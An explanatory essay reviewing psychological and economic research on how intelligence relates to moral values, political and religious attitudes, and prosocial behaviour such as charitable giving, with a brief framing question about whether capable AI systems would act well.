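# Intelligence, Values and the Willingness to Put Others at Risk

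## What do intelligence, values and risk to third parties mean, and how are they measured?

Psychologists, economists and philosophers study how intelligence relates to moral conduct. Psychologists compare people's scores on cognitive tests with their stated values and their behavior. Philosophers disagree about whether better reasoning should lead to better aims. The question now also arises in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, because developers keep building more capable systems and want to know how those systems will treat people.

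The broad question is whether more intelligent people are better people. If they reliably were, that would be some reason to expect capable AI to act well, although going from people to machines needs its own argument. "Better" is too vague to test, so a narrower question is whether more intelligent people are more or less willing to gain from acts that endanger third parties. Third parties are people who would bear a harm without having agreed to the risk, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant or the other drivers on a road.

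### What intelligence tests measure

Intelligence is the general ability to reason, learn and solve problems. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1997), an editorial signed by 52 professors, gives a similar definition and distinguishes intelligence from book learning and test-taking skill. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, object that such definitions are lists of examples. They instead define intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceiving and thinking.

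"Maximal" matters because a test measures what people can do when they try, and people differ in how often they try. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and how much people ordinarily engage in intellectual activity. "Novel" matters because practice can produce a high score that doesn't reflect general ability. Most adults can repeat back about seven digits. After about 250 hours of practice, two college students could repeat 68 and 82, but this kind of training does little or nothing to improve other mental abilities.

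A typical intelligence test contains vocabulary questions, pattern puzzles, memory tasks and arithmetic. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call whatever the tasks have in common general intelligence, or *g*. Because *g* describes differences between people, researchers could not find it by studying one person. Test makers usually set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out scores are, at 15 points. About 3% of Americans score above 130, according to *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*.

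Every question in such a battery needs an answer that experts agree is right, such as the one shape that completes a pattern. Intelligence tests therefore leave out values, since there is no agreed answer to a question like how much of your own income a stranger's safety is worth. They also don't measure honesty or patience. Asking people how clever they are is a poor substitute for testing them. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which self-rated and tested intelligence correlate at about 0.33.

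For AI systems the corresponding term is capability, which means how well a system performs tasks. Gignac and Szodorai define artificial intelligence much as they define human intelligence, but point out that developers often train systems on the content of the tests. A high score may then be more like the students' 82 digits than like a high IQ. "Capability" is the safer word because it describes performance without implying where it comes from.

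### Stated values, moral reasoning, behaviour and reach

Values are what a person or system treats as worth pursuing or protecting, as distinct from what it knows. Researchers mostly measure them by asking people to rate how important things like helping others, wealth or security are in their lives, or how well a description of a kind person fits them. This is easy to do with large samples, but people like to look good, and small differences in wording can change the result. Anglim and colleagues pooled 272 samples totalling 162,636 people and found that intelligence correlated at −0.07 with altruism on one standard personality questionnaire, the NEO inventory, and at +0.10 with compassion on another, the Big Five Aspect Scales. Both correlations are small, and the compassion figure rests on only about 3,000 people, but a researcher using just one of these questionnaires could have reported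 that intelligent people are slightly kinder or slightly less kind, depending on which one they chose.

Moral reasoning is the skill of working out and justifying an answer to a moral problem. The common tests are based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who described six stages of moral development, from fear of punishment to universal principles such as justice. The Defining Issues Test presents five dilemmas and scores, from 0 to 100, how far people justify their choices by principles that serve everyone rather than by personal interest. Its designers avoided interviews because, as the University of Alabama's *About the DIT* explains, people are poor at reporting their own thinking. The Moral Competence Test scores how consistently people apply their principles, whichever principles they favour, including to arguments for the side they oppose. Both tests require people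 to read and weigh arguments, as intelligence tests also do in part, so a correlation between moral reasoning and intelligence may partly reflect an ability that both kinds of test measure.

Skill in moral reasoning may also fail to predict conduct. In *Moral reasoning and moral competence as predictors of cooperative behavior in a social dilemma* (Miranda-Rodríguez, Leenen and colleagues, 2023), 189 Mexican university students took the Defining Issues Test and the Moral Competence Test, then played the prisoner's dilemma for money. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. A score one standard deviation higher on the Defining Issues Test went with 1.11 times the odds of cooperating, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.31, so the data are compatible with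 no effect. For the Moral Competence Test the figure was 1.04.

The better reasoners were not much more cooperative overall, but they were less discouraged when they cooperated and the other player did not. Each such experience cut the odds of cooperating in later rounds by about half among students below the median on both tests, but made almost no difference among students above the median on both. The sample is small, and the statistical models don't include a measure of intelligence, so general ability could explain the result.

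Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits others at some sacrifice to oneself, such as giving to charity. Willingness to impose risk means being ready to gain from an act that may harm third parties. The same person can show both. For example, a man who gives a tenth of his salary to famine relief may also drive home drunk.

A person's reach, meaning the amount of harm they are able to do, is separate from all of these. A cyclist and a refinery manager may be equally careless, but the manager will do far more damage when something goes wrong. If intelligence helps people into positions like the manager's, the harm that intelligent people do could rise even while their willingness to do it stays the same or falls.

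### When does a person take the risk?

A simple rule helps to keep these things apart. Take someone who is self-interested but not indifferent to others, and who is considering an act that benefits her and may hurt third parties. She goes ahead when

b > (w × p × H) + (q × L)

Here b is her gain, w is the weight she gives to other people's losses compared with her own, p is how likely she thinks harm is, and H is the size of the harm. q is how likely she thinks it is that someone will hold her to account, and L is how much she would lose if that happened. The rule is an aid to explanation. People rarely do this calculation, and it leaves out habit, anger, obedience and the belief that certain acts are wrong whatever the gain.

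Suppose a landlord can save $10,000 by putting off the replacement of an old boiler without telling the tenants. She gives their losses a tenth of the weight she gives her own (w = 0.1). She thinks there is a 1% chance of an explosion (p = 0.01), which would do $5,000,000 of harm to them, and a 5% chance of a $40,000 penalty for her. The right side is then (0.1 × 0.01 × $5,000,000) + (0.05 × $40,000) = $5,000 + $2,000 = $7,000. This is less than the $10,000 she would save, so she puts off the replacement. By her own estimate, she exposes the tenants to an expected loss of $50,000 (0.01 × $5,000,000) to save herself $10,000.

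| Case | w | p | q | Right side | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 7 | Takes the risk |
| Cares twice as much | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 12 | Holds back |
| Thinks harm twice as likely | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 12 | Holds back |
| Weighs tenants' losses as her own, but thinks an explosion very unlikely | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.05 | 9.5 | Takes the risk |
| Cares nothing for the tenants, but fears inspectors | 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 12 | Holds back |

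Doubling w has the same effect as doubling p, so an observer who sees only that the landlord replaced the boiler cannot tell whether she cares more or believes the danger is greater. In the last two rows, the landlord with the best values endangers her tenants, while the landlord with the worst values does not. To infer values from conduct, a researcher has to know or hold fixed what people believe about the danger and about their chances of being caught.

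Intelligence could affect every term, often in either direction. An abler person may spot more profitable openings, which raises b, or may have so many honest ways to earn money that 10 is hardly worth pursuing. Philosophers have long disputed whether better reasoning raises w. One answer is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A good reasoner should estimate p more accurately, but the accurate figure may be lower than a nervous person's guess, and a good reasoner may also be better at finding grounds for the figure that suits her. Ability can also extend a person's reach, and so raise H, by opening the way to jobs in which mistakes are large. Someone who cares at all has more reason to hold back when H is large, but the acts she does go ahead with can do more damage. As for q and L, clever people may be better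 at hiding what they did and at foreseeing that they will be found out, and they often have more of a career to lose.

The rule doesn't determine which of these effects is largest. That requires data, most of which are correlations.

### How to read a correlation

A correlation (r) is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures follow a straight-line relationship. At 0, they have no straight-line relationship, and at 1 or −1, you can predict one exactly from the other.

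Someone with an IQ of 145 is 3 standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level about one person in 740 reaches. If intelligence correlated with a good trait such as generosity at r = 0.1, and both followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), her expected generosity would be 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 standard deviations above average. But people with her IQ would vary in generosity almost as much as everyone else does, so her chance of being more generous than average would be about 62%, compared with 50% for someone of average intelligence. At r = 0.5, her expected generosity would be 1.5 standard deviations above average, and her chance of being more generous than average would be about 96%.

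If the correlation between intelligence and generosity is r = 0.1, the more intelligent of two people picked at random is also the more generous about 53% of the time. Intelligence is therefore a poor guide to whom to trust. A correlation this small can still matter across a whole population, and a large enough study will detect it easily, so a statistically significant correlation can be small.

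The calculation for the person with an IQ of 145 also assumes that the straight line continues far above the average, where any study has few people. Anglim and colleagues looked for curved relations between intelligence and personality and found little sign of them. This gives some support for the assumption within the range that most of their samples covered, but weaker support at the extremes.

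### Confounding, families and selection

Two things can correlate because something else affects both, which is called confounding. For example, children of well-off parents may do better on cognitive tests and also grow up with more money to give away. Intelligence would then correlate with generosity even if it did not cause it. Researchers can adjust for parents' income if they have measured it, but there may be other confounders that they did not measure or think of.

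Comparing members of one family avoids part of the problem. If the more intelligent of two sisters is usually also the more generous, the home they shared cannot be the reason. Identical twins also share their inherited genes, whereas ordinary siblings share about half of the genetic variation. These comparisons do not rule out influences that affected only one sibling, such as a head injury or a different school. *Associations Between General and Specific Psychopathology Factors and 10-Year Clinically Relevant Outcomes*, a study of Swedish twins and siblings, warns that the comparisons can even amplify such influences.

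Measurement error can make a correlation shrink or vanish within families, a pattern usually taken to mean that family background produced the correlation. In *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) simulated pairs of siblings in which one trait caused another and family background played no part. They then added random error to the measurement of the causal trait. Because siblings resemble each other, the true differences between them are small, and error makes up a larger share of the measured differences. With 30% of the measured variation due to error, a correlation of 0.4 between siblings and 2,000 pairs, about 90% of the simulated studies showed statistically significant evidence of family confounding, although there was none. Good intelligence batteries contain less error than that (Anglim and colleagues assume about 12%), but the short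 tests that fit into a large survey can contain much more.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because only some people enter the group under study. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) explain it in *Collider scope* with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but if the bell rings and one coin shows tails, the other must show heads. Among the tosses that ring the bell, the two coins' results are therefore negatively related.

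The way company boards choose executives can make ability and character appear linked even when ability has no effect on character. If ability and ruthlessness are unrelated in the population and boards promote people who have plenty of either, executives with less ability will mostly have been promoted for ruthlessness. The ablest executives will therefore seem kinder than their colleagues. If boards instead promote people for ability or caution, the ablest executives will seem more reckless.

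The effect also appears in real data. Munafò and colleagues examined a long-running study of families in the west of England and found no clear relation between mothers' genetic scores for smoking and whether they had a degree. But in a subgroup of about 800 mothers, whom researchers had picked because their DNA samples were complete, those with higher scores were more likely to have a degree. Smokers were less likely to be in the subgroup and graduates were more likely to be, which was enough to produce the link.

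Statistical adjustment can create the same problem. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains in general terms that adjusting for a common cause of two things removes a distortion, while adjusting for a common effect introduces one. Occupation can be both. If ability and ruthlessness both helped people get a job, comparing more and less intelligent people within that job introduces this distortion, even though the comparison may seem fairer.

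## Do more intelligent people hold different values?

On most questionnaires, people who score higher on intelligence tests give less weight to tradition, obedience and religion. Whether they care more or less about others is much less clear, because large studies have found opposite results. That question bears directly on w, the weight a person gives to other people's losses. Views about religion or taxes are only loosely related to w, if at all. A devout believer and an atheist, or a socialist and a supporter of free markets, may be equally careful with a stranger's life.

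### Moral foundations

According to moral foundations theory, people judge right and wrong mostly by intuition, and their intuitions fall into six kinds, called foundations. Two of these, care and equality, protect individuals, so psychologists call them "individualizing". The other four are proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity (the sense that some acts are degrading even if they hurt nobody). Psychologists call these "binding" because they help hold groups together.

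Researchers measure the foundations by asking people to rate statements. *Future of nature, our future*, a study of Poles and Swedes, used the older, 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. People rate from 1 to 6 how relevant considerations such as "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" are to their moral judgments. They also rate how much they agree with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". A revised version, the MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

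Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, used the MFQ-2 in two British studies with 1,320 people in all. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes the procedures. In the first study, 802 people filled in the questionnaire, and 463 of them returned about two weeks later for tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. In the second, 857 new participants completed the questionnaire and the tests in one session, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Dropout between sessions therefore cannot explain a result that appears in both studies.

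Zakharin and Bates compared four models of how intelligence relates to the six moral foundations. Intelligence might have no relation to them, or it might strengthen all of them. It might make people favour the individualizing foundations and reject the binding ones, as some earlier research had suggested. Or it might weaken all six, which they call the morality suppression model.

The results fitted the last model. The coefficient linking general intelligence to the binding foundations was −0.24 in the first study and −0.25 in the second. For the individualizing foundations it was −0.19 and −0.18. These coefficients can be read much like correlations, although such models usually correct for measurement error, which tends to make the numbers somewhat larger. A coefficient of −0.19 implies that people with an IQ of 130 would on average score 0.38 standard deviations below the mean on care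 and equality. About 35% of them would still score above the mean, compared with 50% of people of average intelligence.

According to the suppression account, analytical thinking dampens the quick emotional reactions on which moral intuitions depend. People with strong verbal skills may also be better at arguing their way out of traditional rules, which might explain why verbal ability was separately linked to lower purity scores. However, Zakharin and Bates measured ability and ratings, not the dampening itself. Dolan notes that the causation could also run the other way, if people without strong moral intuitions are drawn to intellectual pursuits. A person who feels little instinctive concern for strangers may still conclude that their safety matters a great deal.

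### Lower ratings or different priorities?

More intelligent people may score lower simply because they use rating scales more cautiously. Someone who quickly thinks of exceptions to a statement about compassion may tick 4 where another person ticks 5, although both would do the same for someone in pain. Such caution would lower scores on all six foundations, as in the British studies. The paper's abstract leaves the direction of causation open, and Dolan lists reliance on self-report among the limitations, but neither mentions cautious rating. Researchers could test for it by adding statements unrelated to morality and checking whether more intelligent people rate those lower too.

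Cautious rating could account for much of the result, because the link with intelligence was only 0.05 to 0.07 stronger for the binding foundations than for the individualizing ones. But it would not easily explain that difference, or purity's separate link with verbal ability, because caution should lower every foundation by a similar amount.

The psychologists Jeromy Anglim and Andrew Marty found a different pattern in a much larger Australian study. As Hedrih (2024) reports in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, 15,522 adults took two ability tests and a 57-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values. Higher scores on the ability tests were weakly associated with more emphasis on benevolence (helping others), universalism (understanding and tolerance) and self-direction, and with less emphasis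 on security, tradition and conformity.

Both studies find that more intelligent people are less attached to tradition or authority, but their results differ on concern for others. The difference may come from the scoring. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaire often subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose Ann and Beth rate the importance of helping others and of tradition from 1 to 6. Ann gives both a 6, while Beth gives helping others a 5 and tradition a 3. Beth rates helping others lower than Ann does, but after the subtraction Beth scores 1 on it and Ann scores 0. If Anglim and Marty used this method, more intelligent people could rate everything lower and still score higher on helping others.

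The landlord deciding whether to replace a boiler has to choose between her tenants' safety and her money, so how she ranks the two is probably a better guide to her decision than how highly she would rate each on a form.

The Australian result also depended on the kind of ability. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill people have built up, such as vocabulary. The links with benevolence, universalism and self-direction came entirely from crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence was related only to less emphasis on security and tradition. People gain much of their crystallized intelligence through education and culture, so the link with benevolence may partly reflect what people have learned rather than how well they reason.

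### Political views

Intelligence has a weak and variable link with economic conservatism, meaning opposition to government intervention in markets and acceptance of economic inequality. *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes*, a meta-analysis by Jedinger and Burger, pooled 20 samples totalling 46,426 people. More intelligent people were slightly more economically conservative, with an average correlation of 0.07.

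The correlation varied widely between samples. It was 0.19 and 0.25 in two studies that followed British children into adulthood, but slightly negative in several samples of American online workers. Jedinger and Burger estimate that 95% of similar future studies would find a correlation between −0.16 and 0.29. The correlation also depended on what researchers asked. Ability correlated at 0.11 with views on particular policies, but at −0.01 with how people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, perhaps because people understand those labels differently.

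The correlation also varied by country, averaging 0.02 in American samples and 0.14 in samples from Scandinavia, Britain and Turkey. Some of this gap may reflect how researchers recruited participants. Correlations averaged 0.13 in representative samples and almost exactly zero in volunteer samples, and seven of the ten volunteer samples were American. Among the five representative American samples, correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.21, so the low American average doesn't show that intelligence is unrelated to economic views in the United States.

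Several influences on economic views may also work against each other. More intelligent people tend to earn more and so have more to lose from redistribution. They may also know more economics, which Jedinger and Burger suggest could make people favour markets more. But they may have less need for security and certainty, and those needs may go with economic conservatism.

On social questions the link runs the other way. Jedinger and Burger cite an earlier meta-analysis of 67 studies in which cognitive ability correlated at −0.20 with conservative attitudes. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* describes earlier findings that people with high verbal ability are more likely to hold certain liberal moral opinions, including tolerance of people who depart from social norms. But ability has no consistent link with the ideology people say they hold.

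In the model, intelligence changes people's opinions without changing their values. On this account, liberals rely mainly on arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives also accept arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. People have to understand an argument before they can tell which kind it is. So if the arguments about harm and fairness mostly favour one policy, more intelligent liberals will be more likely than other liberals to support it, even though both groups have the same values. Intelligence should make less difference among conservatives.

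Similarly, economic opinions don't always reflect values. One person may oppose a minimum wage because she cares little about poor workers, and another because she thinks it would put them out of work. Both would give the same answer on a survey. Political attitudes are therefore weak evidence about w, whichever way they correlate with intelligence.

### Schooling and surroundings

Education may determine whether intelligence affects social attitudes. In a study of Minnesota families, *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test*, Isen, Ludeke and colleagues (2024) asked 3,291 middle-aged parents about obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline of children. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, reports that more intelligent parents were much less traditional among those who had attended college. The link was fairly weak among those whose education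 ended with high school.

The researchers then followed 2,769 of the children from age 17 to age 29. At 17, intelligence was not linked to traditional attitudes, and the teenagers who would later go to college were slightly more traditional than the rest. Over the next twelve years, those who never attended college became slightly more traditional, regardless of their intelligence, while those who attended became less traditional, and the more intelligent ones changed most. The pattern was strongest among people who went on to graduate or professional school.

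Isen and colleagues found that intelligence was linked with how traditional people's attitudes were among college students, but not among people who didn't attend college. If college made everyone less traditional and more intelligent people were more likely to attend, that would explain a link across the whole population, but not one among students alone. Something about college, or about the people who choose it, seems to be necessary for intelligence to make a difference to these attitudes.

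They suggest that more intelligent students absorb more of what their teachers convey. They doubt that fellow students are responsible, because earlier research found that more intelligent people resist peer pressure better. This is a fairly weak argument, since more intelligent students often attend different colleges and so have different peers. They also suggest that more intelligent students may be quicker to notice which opinions carry prestige and adjust what they say. People who skip college also tend to marry and have children earlier, which might make them more traditional for reasons unrelated to teaching.

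If more intelligent students mainly learn the local outlook faster, a college with a traditional outlook should make them more traditional. A mostly white sample from one part of the United States is not enough to tell whether it does. But intelligence and traditional values were not linked at age 17, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence by itself leads people away from those values.

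Trust in others also seems to depend on surroundings. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* describes research in which more intelligent people were more trusting in high-income countries, but the link was much weaker in lower-income ones. One proposed reason is that people who grow up with crime or unreliable institutions have fewer chances to learn that trusting others is worthwhile. Trust is partly a belief about how others will behave, so an intelligent person in a dangerous place may be right to be wary of others.

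### Religion

Researchers have studied religion and intelligence since the 1920s, and most have found that more intelligent people are somewhat less religious. *The relation between intelligence and religiosity* (2013), a meta-analysis of 63 studies, found an average correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and strength of belief among college students and the general population. The link was weaker among people below college age.

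Later estimates are smaller. Dürlinger and Pietschnig's *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* (2022) pooled 89 studies of 201,457 people and found a correlation of −0.14. That figure includes people below college age, which partly explains why it is smaller. Their update, *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings* (2026), covered 126 samples and again found −0.14. In the update, the correlation was −0.15 for religious beliefs and −0.08 for behaviour such as attending services, but this difference was not statistically significant.

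Studies with striking results are easier to publish, so a meta-analysis can exaggerate a link. One method of correcting for this reduced the 2026 estimate to −0.08, while others gave about −0.16 or −0.17. Poor measurement, by contrast, makes a link look weaker. The correlation was −0.12 in studies that used a single intelligence test and about −0.20 in those that used nine or more, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance. Most of the studies came from Western, Christian countries, mostly the United States, so the results may not hold for Hindus or Buddhists.

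Dürlinger and Pietschnig also looked at the beliefs of Americans born in the early 1980s. People with higher test scores were less likely to agree that people should obey religious teachings exactly as written in every situation. This was the clearest link, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.19 across twelve tests. But test scores had almost no relation to whether people thought they needed religion to have good values, or to whether they prayed more than once a day.

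Researchers offer several explanations for the overall link between intelligence and weaker religious belief. More intelligent people may conform less to those around them, or may prefer analytical thinking, which tends to go with weaker belief. Religion may also give people a sense of control and security that more intelligent people can get more easily in other ways. None of these explanations implies that more intelligent people care more or less about others.

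### Harming one person to save several

Sacrificial dilemmas bear more directly on putting third parties at risk. In the best-known kind, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it, but diverting it will kill one other person, who has not agreed to the risk. The consequentialist answer is to sacrifice the one because fewer people die, while the deontological answer is that killing the one is wrong even if it saves more lives. Philosophers disagree about which answer is right, so neither can be used to measure good character.

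According to a leading theory in psychology, people reach the deontological answer through a quick emotional reaction and the consequentialist one through deliberate reasoning. This would suggest that more intelligent people may choose the consequentialist answer more often. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues tested this in *Bright mind, moral mind* (2019), which reports three studies with 675 people, most of them Belgian students and the rest recruited online in North America. Participants took either a 12-minute logic test or a short vocabulary test.

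In two of the studies, participants rated how appropriate each option was in ten dilemmas. The third study used pairs of cases to separate concern for outcomes from a general readiness to do harm. One case might involve torturing someone to stop a bomb, and the other torturing someone to stop them from vandalizing a bus stop. A person who approves of torture in both cases isn't weighing outcomes.

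Across all three studies, the correlation between intelligence and preference for the consequentialist answer was −0.02. The researchers calculated that the data supported the absence of a link about seven times as strongly as the positive link that the theory might lead one to expect. Intelligence had no clear relation to preference for the deontological answer either (r = 0.04).

Some earlier studies found that people who think more reflectively give more consequentialist answers. These studies often used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of arithmetic riddles with tempting wrong answers. In one riddle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Because the sums are easy, people mostly get them wrong by accepting their first thought, which they may do because they are unable to do better or because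 they don't bother to check.

Reflection therefore requires both ability and motivation. Bostyn and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.42 between the Cognitive Reflection Test and general intelligence, so most of the variation in reflection scores is unrelated to ability. Two people with the same IQ can differ widely in how often they stop to think. If stopping to think gives an emotional reaction time to fade, the habit could lead to more consequentialist answers even though intelligence does not. Similarly, Reynolds, Makhanova and colleagues find in *Bound together for God and country* that people who think less analytically endorse the binding foundations more strongly, which is a result about thinking style rather than intelligence.

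Bostyn and colleagues did not measure motivation, so their explanation remains a guess. The evidence that reflection matters is also mixed. They list correlations of 0.39 in a study of 41 people, 0.15 and zero in two larger studies by one team, and 0.08 in another. If the true correlation were 0.15 and intelligence mattered only through reflection scores, the correlation between intelligence and consequentialist answers would be about 0.06 (0.15 × 0.42). Three studies with 675 people could easily miss a correlation that small. Their results do make a large effect of intelligence unlikely, at least in imaginary cases where everyone knows what will happen.

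Even a clear link would have been weak evidence about whether people will put others at risk for gain, because the person at the switch gains nothing from the one person's death, while the landlord saves $10,000.

### Personality

Research on broad personality traits gives little sign that intelligent people are more or less kind than others. Anglim and colleagues found that intelligence correlated most strongly with openness to experience (0.20), which includes curiosity and interest in ideas and art, and neuroticism (−0.09), the tendency to feel anxious or upset, neither of which is a moral trait. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which intelligence had a correlation of 0.00 with agreeableness, which covers kindness and consideration for others, and −0.04 with conscientiousness, which includes being careful and dependable.

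A correlation of zero for a broad trait can conceal small links in opposite directions, such as those with altruism and compassion described earlier.

### How large are the differences?

The table converts some of these results into the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people also scores higher on a given measure. A figure of 50% means no link. The conversion assumes that both measures follow bell curves. The comparison is rough because only some coefficients are corrected for measurement error.

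| Measure | Coefficient | Chance that the more intelligent person scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Binding foundations | −0.24 | 42% |
| Conservative attitudes, 67 studies | −0.20 | 44% |
| Care and equality | −0.19 | 44% |
| Religiosity, 2026 update | −0.14 | 46% |
| Consequentialist answers | −0.02 | 49% |
| Agreeableness | 0.00 | 50% |
| Economic conservatism | 0.07 | 52% |
| Openness to experience | 0.20 | 56% |

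Dürlinger and Pietschnig use a convention that counts correlations as small from 0.10, moderate from 0.20 and large from 0.30. None of these correlations is large, and the moderate ones are with openness, social conservatism and the binding foundations. The Minnesota results suggest that the link with traditional attitudes may depend on going to college. The link with economic views varies too much between samples for the average to be a useful guide to any one country.

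Some estimates of how intelligence relates to concern for others are negative, and others are positive. The most negative is the British result for care and equality (−0.19), which cautious rating may have exaggerated. The most positive numerical estimate is Anglim and colleagues' result for compassion (+0.10). If those two are rough limits, someone with an IQ of 130 would on average be between 0.38 standard deviations less concerned about others than the typical person and 0.20 standard deviations more concerned.

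## Are more intelligent people more generous and cooperative?

Records of what people do are usually better evidence than questionnaires, because people can easily tell a researcher that they value helping others. The largest set of such records comes from Sweden, where *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) linked 1.2 million people's scores on a military intelligence test to official records of whether they later gave to charity, voted and had an eco-friendly car.

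Military service was compulsory for Swedish men at the time, and more than 90% of each birth year went through enlistment at 18 or 19, which limits selection effects. High scorers got more attractive postings, so recruits had a reason to try.

A man counted as a donor if he gave at least 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. Charities reported these gifts to the tax agency, so he didn't have to understand tax forms to be counted. The voting records came from the 2009 European Parliament election. A car counted as eco-friendly if it ran on electricity, ethanol, natural gas or biodiesel. Any member of the household could own it.

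Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* reports the published finding that people who scored one standard deviation higher on intelligence were 40% more likely to give, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have an eco-friendly car. These are relative changes, so they depend on how common each behavior was to begin with. The 2023 working paper by Elinder and Erixson has almost the same estimates and also gives the changes in percentage points, from which the base rates can be calculated.

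| Act | Approximate base rate | Change for one SD of ability | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 17% | +7.1 points | 41% |
| Voted | 43% | +12.8 points | 30% |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 12% | +1.7 points | 14% |

The tax agency recorded charitable giving by about 17% of men with average scores and about 24% of men with scores one standard deviation higher. The correlations with scores are about 0.19 for giving, 0.26 for voting and 0.05 for cars. Among some 3,200 women who had volunteered for service, higher scorers also gave and voted more, but the link with cars was not statistically significant.

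### Comparing twin brothers

To remove the influence of family background, Elinder and Erixson compared almost 6,000 pairs of twin brothers. Their model has the form

y = βC + γP + F + error

Here y is 1 if a man gave to charity and 0 if he didn't, C is his test score, and P is a rating of his personality from the military's psychological assessment. F stands for everything he shares with his twin, such as their parents' income and religion. Subtracting one brother's equation from the other's gives

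y₁ − y₂ = β(C₁ − C₂) + γ(P₁ − P₂) + error

F is the same for both brothers, so it cancels out even though nobody measured it. β then measures how much more likely the higher-scoring brother is to give. The brothers differed by at least one point on the test's nine-point scale in about 70% of the pairs.

In the working paper, the increase in giving among these twins fell from 7.6 percentage points to 4.7, and the increase in voting fell from 12.9 to 4.8. Shared influences seem to explain over a third of the link with giving and nearly two-thirds of the link with voting. After accounting for these influences, the relative increases were 26% for giving, 11% for voting and 13% for cars. The reported p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 25% for cars, while the interval for giving must lie within 6% to 46% and the interval for voting within 3% to 19%.

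Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, describes the published comparison of 5,786 twin pairs. The more intelligent twin was still more likely to give to charity and to vote, but the result for cars was no longer statistically significant. The link with cars was weak even before the twin comparison, so the evidence linking intelligence to prosocial behaviour rests mainly on giving and voting.

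Errors in test scores can make a real link look weaker within families, but correcting for them barely changed the working paper's results. A more serious limitation is that the pairs include non-identical twins, so one brother may have inherited both higher ability and, separately, a more generous temperament.

### A sibling study from Wisconsin

*Learning to give* (2026) takes a different approach to family background, using data on participants in the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study and their siblings, including their polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up many small genetic differences that predict a trait, in this case how long people stay in education or how well they do on cognitive tests. Chance determines which variants each sibling inherits, so family background cannot explain why one sibling has a higher score than another.

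People with a higher genetic score for education were more likely to give blood, donate to charity and do volunteer work. The score explained about 2% of the variation in these behaviours, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14. The environment that siblings share accounted for about a quarter of the link between these behaviours and educational attainment, but did not affect their link with cognitive performance.

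Both studies point to a link that family background doesn't fully explain. Their estimates of how much it explains differ, perhaps partly because the Swedish study included voting, where the shared influences were largest. Some of the Swedish pairs were presumably identical twins, and comparing those removes genetic influences as well.

In Wisconsin, the link with the genetic score for education also shrank considerably after the researchers accounted for how much education people had received. The genes may matter largely because they help people stay in school, where they learn to volunteer or meet others who do.

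### Do money and schooling explain it?

More intelligent people tend to earn more and so can better afford to give, but Elinder and Erixson still found a link between intelligence and giving in Sweden after adjusting for income. That adjustment doesn't entirely remove the influence of money, because the more intelligent of two men on the same salary may be more confident of replacing what he gives away. He may therefore give more even if he cares no more about the recipients.

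Education explains part of the link in the published study, but most of the link remains after adjusting for education, income and family circumstances together. In the working paper, adjusting for similar factors made little difference. These adjustments cannot isolate the effect of education, because people who stay in education may already differ in how much they want to contribute.

A school reform provides a better test. In the 1950s and 1960s, Sweden lengthened compulsory education and put more emphasis on good citizenship, and municipalities adopted the change at different times. *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving* (Elinder, 2019), the final report of the project behind the Swedish study, reports that pupils in the new system were no more generous to charities, and no more likely to give blood or vote, than pupils in the old one. Extra years of basic schooling therefore don't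 seem to be enough to increase these behaviours, although university might still have an effect, as it may on traditional attitudes.

### Help that nobody records

Tax records leave out most everyday kindness. Nakamura, Węziak-Białowolska and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic variation in charitable giving and helping across 22 countries*, cite a 2021 worldwide survey in which 62% of people said they had helped a stranger in the past month, compared with 35% who had donated to charity. They also note that some earlier studies find that people with less education and income give more informal help, while others find the opposite.

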